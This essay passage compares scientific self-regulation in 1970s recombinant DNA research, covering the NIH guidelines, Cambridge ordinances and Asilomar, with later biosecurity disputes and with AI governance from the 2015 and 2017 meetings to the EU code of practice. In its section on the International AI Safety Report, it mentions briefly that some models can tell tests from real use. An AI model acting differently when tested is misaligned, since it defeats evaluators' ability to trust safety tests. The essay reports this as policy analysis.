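The group eventually published a version of the experiment that used a certified plasmid, pMB9. Some people doubted that account because the researchers finished the work only three weeks after NIH certified pMB9. A writer who spent 95 days in Boyer's laboratory around this time found young scientists racing so hard that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules."

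Goodman's laboratory was the kind that rules tied to public money are meant to control. The rule had some effect, since the researchers destroyed their bacteria and the breach raised doubts about whether the university could patent the results. But a funder can punish only the violations it knows about, and NIH depended on the laboratory to report its own mistake. A researcher racing competitors had good reason not to report it.

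Gilbert's group could not copy human insulin DNA in Cambridge, because the work required a P4 laboratory, the highest level of containment, and the city's 1977 ordinance banned P4 work. Gilbert had helped to found Biogen, a biotechnology company based in Switzerland. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, reports that Gilbert used his connections through the company to carry out gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British centre for research on biological warfare. According to Yi, the group was limited to copying rat genes there.

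Gilbert left because of a local ban, but he did not escape regulation, since he worked under very strict containment in Britain. For this experiment, the NIH containment rule held even though it was expensive and inconvenient. The ban protected the residents of Cambridge by sending the work to a specialised laboratory elsewhere, which seems sensible. This worked because Britain had a suitable laboratory with its own rules.

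Genentech found that it could avoid the rule by building the insulin gene from scratch. Its first $100,000 of venture capital, from Kleiner-Perkins, paid for work in Boyer's university laboratory. Boyer had seen breaches of the guidelines derail other projects, and he did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. In February 1977 he approached Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, about making the gene. Riggs later recalled that the recombinant DNA controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan."

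The NIH guidelines did not cover genes that chemists assembled piece by piece. The strictest rules addressed unknown DNA, which might carry a hidden virus, and a chemist who built a gene this way knew exactly what it contained. Genentech's team practised on somatostatin and then made insulin in September 1978, which won the company a contract with Eli Lilly. Yi argues that the race to make insulin might have ended differently without Asilomar.

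Genentech avoided the rule by removing most of the hazard the rule addressed. The guidelines rewarded a safer method, though nobody at NIH had planned this. They could influence a private company because it still relied on a university laboratory, so while an industry is young, a rule tied to public money can affect companies that don't receive that money. That influence fades as companies build their own laboratories, which gives Berg's deadline some basis.

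### How far companies followed rules that did not bind them

Grace reports that companies, which many people had expected to ignore the guidelines, followed them more rigorously than most academic laboratories did, because they had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety. Liability was an obvious incentive, since a court could easily hold a company's failure to follow published federal safety rules against it.

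The best-documented breach in the insulin race took place at a university, which is consistent with Grace's claim. But NIH received a report on UCSF because the university had to follow NIH's rules, whereas a company that broke a voluntary rule did not have to tell NIH. The lack of recorded violations by companies is therefore weak evidence that they committed few. A convincing test would need inspections of both kinds of laboratory, and neither Grace nor Yi cites any.

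Some companies came under the guidelines by agreement. In 1976 Cohen told a meeting at MIT that Stanford intended to require companies that licensed its patent to follow the NIH guidelines. The patent covered the basic method that nearly every company wanted to use, so a licence could bind companies to the guidelines as a grant bound universities. But Stanford would have had to enforce the guidelines against its own customers, whom it had a financial reason to keep. Reimers had written in 1974 that the main safeguard against misuse was the responsible conduct of scientists, rather than patent rights.

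Other companies accepted outside scrutiny for local reasons. Scheffler reports that several firms asked MIT's biohazards committee to review their plans before seeking public approval. A Boston hospital promised to write the NIH guidelines into the lease of a biotechnology company that wanted to rent space there. These arrangements worked because young companies needed things like buildings, permits and investors' confidence, which other people controlled.

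Companies could also look for places with looser rules. Genentech's general counsel recalled that the company chose industrial South San Francisco because it was worried about demands for regulation elsewhere. Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville, next to Berkeley, and when Emeryville passed its own rules, the company stayed, hoping that nobody would enforce them. These choices are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies were keen to comply. Companies may well have taken more care in the laboratory than universities did, while also trying to make sure that nobody could force them to.

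### Local rules written after the companies arrived

Towns in greater Boston kept passing rules on recombinant DNA long after companies dominated its use, which is the strongest evidence against Berg's claim that company dominance would make regulation impossible. Scheffler counts ninety communities with their own regulations by 2024. They were responding to commercial work, which soon accounted for at least 95% of the technique's use.

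Biogen's arrival in Cambridge shows how such rules came about. By 1980 the committee that enforced the city's ordinance had lost so many members that it could no longer act. When Biogen wrote to ask about opening a laboratory, it emerged that the council had accidentally repealed the whole law in 1978. Biogen then helped to write a new ordinance, even though it could have asked the city to go without one.

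Its executives had practical reasons. Their American scientific advisers insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT, and one manager wrote from Geneva that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought", whereas nobody knew what neighbouring towns would do. Another company, the Genetics Institute, proved him right when it planned a laboratory in Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents turned up to question the company, and officials seemed ready to consider a complete ban, so it gave up the site. It moved to Boston, faced another dispute and a new ordinance there, and settled in Cambridge in 1982.

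The Cambridge council passed the new law in April 1981 by eight votes to one. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring for its staff, and the cost of complying. The city had considered reviewing each company's permit every year, but Biogen objected that officials could then shut down an expensive plant at any time. The final law met this objection by replacing the annual review with an annual inspection. Biogen had helped to draft the ordinance, and the company's president said that it held "no surprises".

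The promise of products did change local politics much as Berg thought it had changed national politics. Vellucci, the mayor who had demanded a guarantee of complete safety, cast the only vote against the 1981 ordinance. A year later, according to the head of the Genetics Institute, he said privately that he would "roast" the company at a public hearing but wanted the jobs and taxes it would bring. When Biogen applied to build a pilot factory in 1982, no residents came to object. The prospect of money had made people less hostile to the industry, but the rules stayed in force.

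Companies still had reason to follow the rules. On 4 June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink, although the company had told the city it would sterilise its waste before it reached the sewers. Biogen said the bacteria were harmless, but its president sampled water from nearby drains and answered questions from city officials. The city's ordinance and a pending application gave him more reason to do both.

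Local rules had one serious weakness, which was that a company could avoid them by locating elsewhere. In its first letter to Cambridge, Biogen pointed out that the city was "only a preference" and that the company could go elsewhere in the United States. A council bargaining with a company that can leave may have to settle for milder terms, especially if the city needs the taxes. Even dozens of local ordinances in Massachusetts could not replace a federal law, which would have applied in Emeryville and South San Francisco as well as Cambridge.

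## Whether public funding makes scientists impartial

Biogen helped write the ordinance that Cambridge then applied to it, and the company's interest in mild terms was obvious. The biologists at Asilomar also wrote rules for their own laboratories, and Berg's claim depends on whether they had less motive than a company to write those rules in their own favor.

### What each group stands to gain

Both groups gain when research goes ahead, though in different ways.

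| | Publicly funded scientists | Company researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Jobs and promotion depend on publishing | Salary and shares depend on the employer's success |
| Being first | Credit, prizes and better students | Market position and patents |
| Money for research | Grants, which go to people with recent results | A budget that managers can cut |
| Regulation | Freedom to choose experiments | Freedom to sell products, and perhaps rules that hold back rivals |

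Corporate and academic researchers differ most in how much money they personally stand to gain. A company researcher may hold shares worth more than years of her salary, while a professor rarely gets rich from one experiment unless he also has a stake in a firm, as some biologists did in the 1970s. But an academic's interest can be just as strong. A year's delay can end the career of a young scientist on a two-year contract, while a company may lose only one product.

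People can also act against their interests. Janet Mertz, whose description of Berg's experiment alarmed Pollack in 1971, gave up what she called a really good thesis project, though she was upset to lose it. In an interview that Grace quotes, she said she did not want to be responsible for such a danger even if the chance of it was one in 10³⁰.

### Avoiding regulation as a motive at Asilomar

The organisers of the 1975 conference wanted both to protect the public and to keep control of their field. Berg told Grace that scientists wrote recommendations themselves partly because of the threat of badly designed regulation. Brenner repeatedly warned the participants that if they did nothing, the public would condemn them as self-serving and the government might step in. Baltimore later defended involving society by saying that "society could block us" from realising the benefits of the work.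 Singer, who thought legislation would be inflexible, wrote in 1976 that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation".

Herbert Boyer, who co-founded Genentech soon after the meeting, remembered it as an attempt to regulate science from within so that the government would not, which seemed self-serving to him.

Wanting to keep legislators away did not necessarily weaken the rules, because scientists with that aim had to produce rules that looked strict. The Asilomar rules were stricter than the hazard turned out to require. The motive may have done more harm to candour. One working group disagreed with the recommendations, and the organisers would not publish its view at length beside their own. Sheldon Krimsky, the historian who sat on the Cambridge review board, suspected they feared that open disagreement would encourage others to take over. If he was right, officials who relied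 on the statement were misled about how far the experts agreed.

### Safe experiments and other people's experiments

The scientists of 1975 were also biased in favor of their own experiments, and several of them noticed it. Berg wrote in 2008 that he was struck by how readily scientists acknowledged the risks in others' experiments "but not in their own". He had earlier described colleagues drawing a circle around their own work and declaring it pure. Watson said much the same about the participants. Pollack said that "a shade comes over your eyes" when a problem affects your own research, and he included himself.

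Grace adds Singer to the list, but the remark she cites is milder. Singer thought younger scientists were more likely to raise broad social questions, except for those working mainly on the research under discussion. This fits the pattern, though Singer did not quite accuse anyone of thinking their own experiments were safe.

One innocent explanation is that a researcher knows her own experiment best, so if all the experiments were safe, she would see this first in her own case. Grace doubts that this is enough, because well-informed experts could have settled such differences by talking to each other. Researchers may also have been too frightened of other laboratories' work rather than too relaxed about their own. No known harm has occurred since then, which is consistent with that possibility, but nobody in 1975 could have counted on this outcome.

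Whatever the explanation, the bias came from involvement in the research, and the scientists who described it were mostly describing academics. Public funding does not remove the bias. Judgement by colleagues who are not waiting to run a similar experiment might, but a committee drawn entirely from one specialty would have few such members.

### Green's comparison with technology ethics

Academics and companies that want to keep control of their work may use similar methods. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, argues this by comparing Asilomar with the ethics principles, boards and toolkits that technology companies adopted in the late 2010s. His account of Asilomar's history relies on Susan Wright, who concluded that "self-interest, not altruism, was most evident at Asilomar".

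In this account, the biologists protected their independence in two steps. First, they kept the most controversial uses of genetic engineering off the agenda, which helped them look united and responsible. Then they treated the rest as a technical problem that only biologists could credibly discuss. Green sees the same steps in computing. A company faced with whether it should build a system at all may instead ask how to build it fairly, and then offer a mathematical measure of fairness as the answer.

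Green's clearest example is the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had 52 members, only four of them ethicists. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had the job of drafting "red lines" that AI applications should not cross. Metzinger says industry representatives who wanted a more positive vision had the red lines removed. Green compares this with how the organisers left out certain subjects in 1975.

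The comparison is persuasive about method, but the judgement about motive is hard to test. If lax rules would have shown that the biologists were selfish, and strict rules show that they were protecting their independence, then no rules could count as evidence of altruism. The rules also slowed the biologists' own research. Watson recalled a delay of about two years before he could do the experiments he wanted. He later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations.

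Green's own evidence also suggests that dissent is riskier for corporate researchers than for publicly funded ones. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team, wrote a paper with outside co-authors on the harms of large language models. Google tried to make them retract it, and both women lost their jobs, though Google maintained that Gebru had resigned. Nobody at Asilomar could fire Cohen or Lederberg for voting no. Scientists there did face social pressure, which is easier to resist than pressure from an employer. Cohen and Boyer complained that the atmosphere was so unpleasant that people were afraid to say what they thought.

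### The dispute over bird flu research

In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin each submitted a paper on how H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread between mammals. The US National Institutes of Health had paid for both projects. Supporters said the results would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain. Critics feared that they would help someone make one, or that the virus might escape from a laboratory.

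Nobody had clear authority to decide whether the papers should appear. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details, but it could not order them to. In February 2012 a small meeting at the World Health Organization, in which influenza researchers were prominent, favoured full publication after a delay. The board then considered revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to obtain an export licence. Both papers appeared in full in the spring and early summer of 2012.

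Meanwhile, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, had announced a voluntary pause in January. It was meant to last 60 days but lasted about a year. As in 1974, scientists paused their own experiments without a law requiring it. But this time they acted after the experiments had been done and critics were already objecting, and they defended the value of the work in their announcement. The funder had approved the projects before this argument began. In 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for some experiments of this kind until 2017.

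Baltimore told Grace that the question of which influenza research to publish was close enough to a scientific one that a conference like Asilomar might help. It would have needed different participants, though, because the best-informed people had built their careers on the research, and public funding had not made them impartial about it.

### He Jiankui's two positions

He Jiankui violated a different norm, the one against editing human embryos to start a pregnancy. The organisers of the 2015 summit, which Berg and Baltimore had helped bring about, said at its close that doing this would be irresponsible before scientists had settled the safety questions and society had reached broad agreement. In November 2018, He announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison the following year.

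He Jiankui was an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology, a public university in Shenzhen, though he was on unpaid leave at the time. He had also founded companies, including one that made DNA sequencing machines. Because he had ties to both academia and business, his case is weak evidence against either. Chinese investigators said that he had pursued personal fame and profit, raised his own funding and evaded supervision. The wish to be first would have been enough to tempt even a scientist with no business interests.

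The behaviour of He Jiankui's colleagues is better evidence of academic norms. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had urged him to stop, but none warned the public. Pollack's objection in 1971 had worked because Berg cared what his colleagues thought, whereas He Jiankui went ahead despite similar objections. Baltimore, who chaired the 2018 summit's organising committee, called the affair "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community".

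### What company money does in medicine

Medical trials offer a better measure of how much company money changes scientists' judgement than historical episodes, which cannot show the size of the effect. Thousands of trials compare treatments in similar ways, and most name their funders. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pooled this evidence from 75 papers on drugs and medical devices, each comparing industry-sponsored studies with studies that had other support. Those papers examined more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

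The review reports its findings as risk ratios. A ratio of 1 would mean that favourable results were equally common in both groups.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors | 95% confidence interval | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
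| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |

If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 76 of every 100 industry studies would find the same. That difference is substantial, but most studies in both groups would still find that the treatment worked.

Careless methods do not explain the difference. The reviewers found no gap between the two groups in how researchers assigned patients to treatments or in selective reporting, and industry studies were more often properly blinded, meaning that people did not know who was getting which treatment. Companies may mostly pay for trials of drugs they already expect to succeed, which could explain some of the favourable results without any bias. But this does not explain why Cochrane also found that conclusions matched results less often in industry studies (a ratio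 of 0.83), since conclusions should match results however good the drug is.

A sponsor may influence a trial's results even when none of its employees are authors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry sponsorship. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Of the 80 trials with no industry author, 79% favoured the sponsor. These figures include no independent trials as a baseline, so they show how results varied with the degree of company involvement, but not the total effect of that involvement.

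This evidence supports Berg's suspicion of company influence, but he was concerned with early research and its dangers, whereas most of these trials tested whether a nearly finished product worked. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that less is known about industry money in basic science. The estimate for harms, the outcome closest to Berg's concern, is so uncertain that industry studies could be either much more favourable to the product than other studies or less favourable.

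### Company money among AI academics

Estimates of industry's ties to AI academics vary because researchers count different kinds of ties. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) checked whether computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto had received money from large technology companies. They could determine the funding of 149 professors, 77 of whom (52%) had at some point won a grant or award from such a company. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 out of 33 had. Including graduate funding and past jobs raised that number to 32 out of 33.

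That last figure counts an internship ten years ago the same as a current grant. It also leaves out 16 ethics researchers whose ties are unknown. If none of them had any, the share would fall from 97% to 65%. The four universities are among the richest in the field, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used a narrower measure, the funding that authors acknowledge in each paper. Across ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022, companies funded 10% of papers, while public or non-profit bodies funded 51%. The company share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These are minimum figures, since authors do not always acknowledge their funders. Company-funded papers were three times as likely as other funded papers to be highly cited.

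Counting authors' employers gives a higher figure. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, checked 58,687 papers on language processing, the branch of AI that produced today's chatbots. About 28% had at least one author with an industry affiliation, and in 2024 more than a third did. Only 2.7% came from industry authors alone, so most industry involvement was collaboration with academics, which makes Berg's two groups hard to separate. The field's main association did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest at its conferences.

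The newest counts suggest that collaboration remains common. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) classified 18,335 of 44,832 AI preprints (papers posted before peer review) from 2025 as academic, 2,594 as industry and 7,441 as mixed, leaving 16,462 unclassified. In a hand check of 50 of the unclassified papers, 62% were academic and 30% were mixed. If that small sample is typical, about 64% of all the preprints were purely academic and 28% were mixed.

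*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that companies appear on a smaller share of papers at five major AI conferences than at their peak between 2018 and 2021. The remaining industry papers now document their methods better than academic papers do. That counts against a simple contrast between open universities and secretive firms, although companies may be publishing only work that no longer gives them an advantage.

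None of these studies shows that the money changed anyone's conclusions. Research on social media, which involves some of the same companies, comes closer. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals. Of the 295, 49% had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft that were covered by the journals' disclosure rules, but only 20% disclosed any tie. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had an author with such ties.

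Only 21% of the authors had company ties, but nearly all of those who published often in these journals did, as did a third of the academic editors. Papers with company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and scarce in research on how platforms shape behaviour. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't prove that companies caused this, since scientists who study users may simply need company data more often. Still, a company that wants to avoid regulation has less to fear from research into its users' mistakes than from research into its own design, and it can encourage the first kind without falsifying anything.

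*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of published AI researchers, compares fairly directly how researchers in academia and industry judge danger. Both groups gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction. When asked about AI that could match people at every task, industry respondents gave a median probability of 12.75% to an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% among academics, and both groups gave 5% to an extremely bad one. These results suggest that working for a company has not made researchers much less worried about the field as a whole, but they don't show whether researchers excuse their own projects, because the questions were about AI in general.

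### The limits of public money

Public funders have interests too, and people outside science can influence them. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds worked with elected politicians to deny US health department money to Glantz, a scientist who opposed the tobacco industry and was vulnerable to this pressure because his funding was public.

Political control of American research grants became much more open in 2025. NIH cancelled large numbers of grants on subjects the new administration opposed, including diversity and gender identity. In August an executive order required federal agencies to have senior political appointees review new awards, which had to advance the president's priorities, and to write terms that would make grants easier to cancel. The same month, the Supreme Court allowed NIH's cancellations to take effect while lawsuits continued.

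A scientist who depends on government grants has a reason to avoid conclusions the government dislikes, much as a company researcher has a reason to avoid embarrassing her employer. The risk of bias is greatest when the government wants a technology to advance quickly. But the government can also use its control over funding to promote safety. That kind of control made the NIH guidelines effective, and the president used it in May 2025 when he ordered a halt to federal funding for some dangerous experiments on pathogens.

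Public control of research has checks that company management lacks. Universities and states could challenge the cancellations in court. The administration asked Congress to cut NIH's 2026 budget by about 40%, but Congress increased it slightly. When managers stop a company researcher's project, the researcher can rarely appeal to anyone and may have signed an agreement not to discuss it.

Academics and company researchers therefore differ in degree. Both want to be first, to keep working and to avoid outside rules, but academics usually have less money at stake and more freedom to object. The gap varies by person. A tenured professor with several funders and no shares is much freer than a Google employee, but a professor with a company grant and a start-up may not be. This supports a weaker version of Berg's claim, that universities are a good place to look for independent judges, though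 a university post does not in itself make someone independent.

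## Whether academic scientists can still set the norms for AI

Whether and when Berg's deadline passed in AI depends on whether one measures company dominance by models, computers, people or papers. The deadline has not yet passed if one counts papers.

### When companies took the lead

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson described the shift of AI research from universities to companies in a 2023 paper in *Science*. According to MIT Sloan's summary, companies hired 21% of new North American PhDs in AI in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Thompson said that academics were being priced out.

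The largest models are also the most expensive, so this count may exaggerate companies' share of the important work. The annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) uses a broader, hand-picked list, including models that advanced the state of the art or were heavily cited. The *2023 AI Index Report* (2023) found that universities released most of the significant models until 2014, when industry took over. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and universities produced one. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that universities had produced none the year before. The list counts a model as a collaboration only if industry and academia each supply at least 30% of its authors, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of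 publication* (2026). Some academic contributions are therefore counted as industry work, but probably too few to change the picture.

Public institutions kept their lead in computing power for longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the private sector held 40% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2019 and 80% in 2025. Private capacity grew 2.7-fold each year and public capacity 1.8-fold. At those rates, companies came to hold more than half of the total in about 2020. The estimate is based on a small sample of the world's AI supercomputers, so the exact year is uncertain, but the change is very large. By Epoch AI's count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Universities can rent time on some of these machines if they can afford it.

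The shift of new AI PhDs to industry began earlier and has since partly reversed. IEEE Spectrum (2023) reported that industry and academia hired nearly equal shares in 2011. In 2012, industry hired 101 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada, and academia hired 47. Industry's share peaked at 77% in 2022 and fell to 65% in 2024, because academic hires rose from 79 to 145 while industry hires barely changed (280 and 288). Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of an academic brain drain. But the figures cover only first jobs, and companies also recruit established professors.

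| Measure | When companies took the lead | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| First jobs of new AI PhDs | 2012 | 65% industry in 2024 |
| Notable models | About 2014 | 92% industry and 1% academia in 2025 |
| Computing power | About 2020 | 80% private in 2025 |
| Published papers | They have not | 11% industry and 68% academia in 2024 |

Academics also publish more papers than companies do about foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted 4,851 from academic institutions and 1,425 from companies, although Google and Microsoft each published more than any single university. Industry accounted for 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2022 and six in 2024. Company secrecy probably explains some of this academic lead. *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good*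 (2025), by Stanford HAI's leaders, says that Google DeepMind has introduced six-month embargoes on papers and no longer publishes technical details of its leading models.

For Berg's purposes, funding matters more than publications, because a funder's rules apply only to the research it pays for. In 2021, US agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI. Google's parent company had spent that much on DeepMind alone in 2019, a comparison that *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also makes. Companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, though that total covers far more than research. In drug research, by contrast, companies have paid for roughly half, and governments and non-profits for the rest. A rule attached to American AI grants in 2021 would have applied to university laboratories but not to most of the work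 on the largest models.

### Whether scientists missed an early chance

If companies came to dominate AI between 2012 and 2020, Berg's advice would have applied before then. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students at the University of Toronto trained an image-recognition program on two video-game graphics cards. Its success started the current boom, and Google bought their company the next year. Following Berg's advice would have meant asking the public to help regulate a program that classified photographs. Unlike biologists in 1974, AI researchers in 2012 had no list of experiments they feared, so a rule written then would probably have restricted the wrong things.

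Academics did have one norm, openness about methods, that would have been useful whatever the danger turned out to be. It weakened as companies took over. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open training code as came without any. In 2025, 80 of 95 came without any, and only four had fully open code. This makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results or check safety claims. It is also better evidence for Berg's view than any of the failed meetings, because scientists had an established norm and lost it after companies came to dominate. Some of the secrecy is for safety, but the companies had a commercial reason to keep their methods private anyway.

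Funders might have protected that norm by building large public computers and requiring users to disclose their methods. Public institutions still owned most of the AI computing capacity in Epoch AI's sample in 2019, so there was time to do it. But many of those machines also served other sciences, and governments would have had to keep buying new ones as fast as the companies did.

### The meetings of 2015 and 2017

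In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark had helped to found, held a private conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI and kept journalists out. Academics such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, met Elon Musk and the founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before. Afterwards the institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", with a list of suggested questions, and thousands of people signed it. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and that summer it announced grants to 37 projects.

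The meeting helped make AI safety a respectable research subject, which some of its participants had wanted for years. But the letter called on researchers to take on new work and signing it required no sacrifice, whereas the biologists of 1974 had asked their colleagues to give up experiments.

Two years later the institute took more than 100 people to Asilomar itself, including AI researchers from universities and companies, economists, lawyers and philosophers. The organisers had already condensed recommendations from recent reports on AI into a draft list of principles. Participants commented on the draft in a survey, revised it in small groups at the meeting, and then voted on each principle. The organisers kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

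The Asilomar AI Principles cover research, ethics and longer-term dangers. They call for teams to cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards" and for strict controls on systems that can improve themselves. Anthropic's research threshold now addresses a similar danger. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Yann LeCun of Facebook signed the principles, as did thousands of others.

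The principles were not binding. They did not define corner-cutting or make anyone responsible for detecting it, and no funder made them a condition of its grants. California's legislature endorsed them in 2018 without creating any duty to follow them. The voting rule was partly responsible, because it would have been hard to get 90% support for a principle specific enough to stop someone's project when the voters included the people running such projects. In 1975, by contrast, Berg could accept a few angry votes against a detailed statement, which NIH then turned into rules.

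### The pause letter of 2023

The institute's next letter appeared on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and one of the founders of modern AI, were among the first to sign. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

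None of those companies announced a pause in response. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the letter missed most of the technical nuance and that his company was not then training GPT-5. Musk had signed the letter, yet in July he announced a new AI company, xAI. When companies paused parts of their work in 2026, they did so for their own reasons and on their own terms.

Governments responded more than companies did. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety promises from seven companies, and in November Britain held an international summit at Bletchley Park. The letter may have helped by showing that eminent scientists were worried, but ChatGPT had already made politicians pay attention to AI, so they might have acted anyway.

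| | 1975 | 2015 | 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of field | About 150 people could roughly speak for it | More than 100,000 AI papers a year | Larger again | Nearly 250,000 AI papers a year |
| Concreteness of hazard | Named types of experiment | Questions about future systems | General principles | Training beyond GPT-4, with no agreed measure of power |
| Control over funding | NIH paid for over 90% of the work | A private gift paid for the new grants | Companies paid for most leading models | Companies paid for nearly all frontier training |
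| Presence of firms | A few company scientists | DeepMind's founders attended | Senior people from several AI companies attended | Companies ran the experiments in question |

Biologists kept to the 1974 moratorium before NIH attached any rules to its money, so lack of control over funding cannot fully explain why the 2023 letter failed. A more important difference is that Berg, Boyer and Cohen, who signed in 1974, were restricting their own line of research and asking colleagues to join them. Most of the people who signed in 2023 had no plans to train a model larger than GPT-4 and were asking others to stop.

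The request was also much broader. In 1974 a biologist could give up two types of experiment and carry on with the rest of her research. A company that stopped training larger models would have given up its main product while its rivals might have continued. Even a company that wanted to comply would have struggled to tell when it had exceeded the limit, because the letter gave no way to compare a half-trained model with GPT-4.

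### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park agreed to support a scientific review of AI's capabilities and risks, and Britain asked Bengio to lead it. The first full report appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Company staff could comment on drafts, but Bengio and the independent writers had the final say.

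The International AI Safety Report summarises what researchers know and where they disagree, so that governments which distrust one another can start from the same evidence. It does not recommend policies. The first edition described an "evidence dilemma" about when to act, much like Collingridge's. The 2026 edition reported that 12 companies had published or updated frontier safety frameworks during 2025. It also warned that some models can now distinguish tests from real use, which makes tests less reliable.

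Academics led the International AI Safety Report, which describes the dangers of AI, years after companies had taken over most of the research. Describing the danger was half of the work at Asilomar in 1975. The other half was deciding what laboratories must do about it, which the report deliberately leaves to governments. The report also relies heavily on what companies choose to disclose, and the United States backed the first edition but not the second. It is therefore only modest evidence against Berg's claim that it is too late for scientists to set the norms once companies dominate the research.

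### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a stronger test, because academics drafted much of it and it is backed by law. The EU AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with extra duties for models powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". The Act states these duties broadly, so the European Commission had outside experts write a code explaining how to meet them.

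The Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them from universities. Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the one on risk assessment. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who had moved to Stanford, led the work on how companies govern themselves. Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor in Frankfurt, jointly led the work on transparency and copyright. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and elsewhere could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

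It has three chapters. The ones on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, and the one on safety and security applies only to the most powerful. A company that follows the safety chapter works through roughly these steps:

1. It writes a framework that says how it will judge and manage severe risks.
2. It tests each new model for those risks and decides whether they are acceptable.
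3. It adds safeguards, and protects the model against theft.
4. It sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model before releasing it, and later reports any serious incidents.

Much of this resembles the companies' own safety policies, so the academics were revising norms that companies had written first. This is roughly the reverse of what Berg recommended. The academics also added a requirement that the voluntary policies lacked, which is that a company must now show its reasoning to a public authority that can question it.

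The text became easier on companies as it developed. The first draft treated large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but by the third it had moved to a list of further risks to consider. The risks every company had to assess were now chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. The final code calls for outside evaluators but allows exceptions, for example when a model is about as safe as one already assessed, or when the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. Companies had pressed for a simpler code, and campaigners complained that model developers got their own workshops with the chairs. But other participants also wanted changes, so it is hard to say how many of these concessions the companies won.

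By August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

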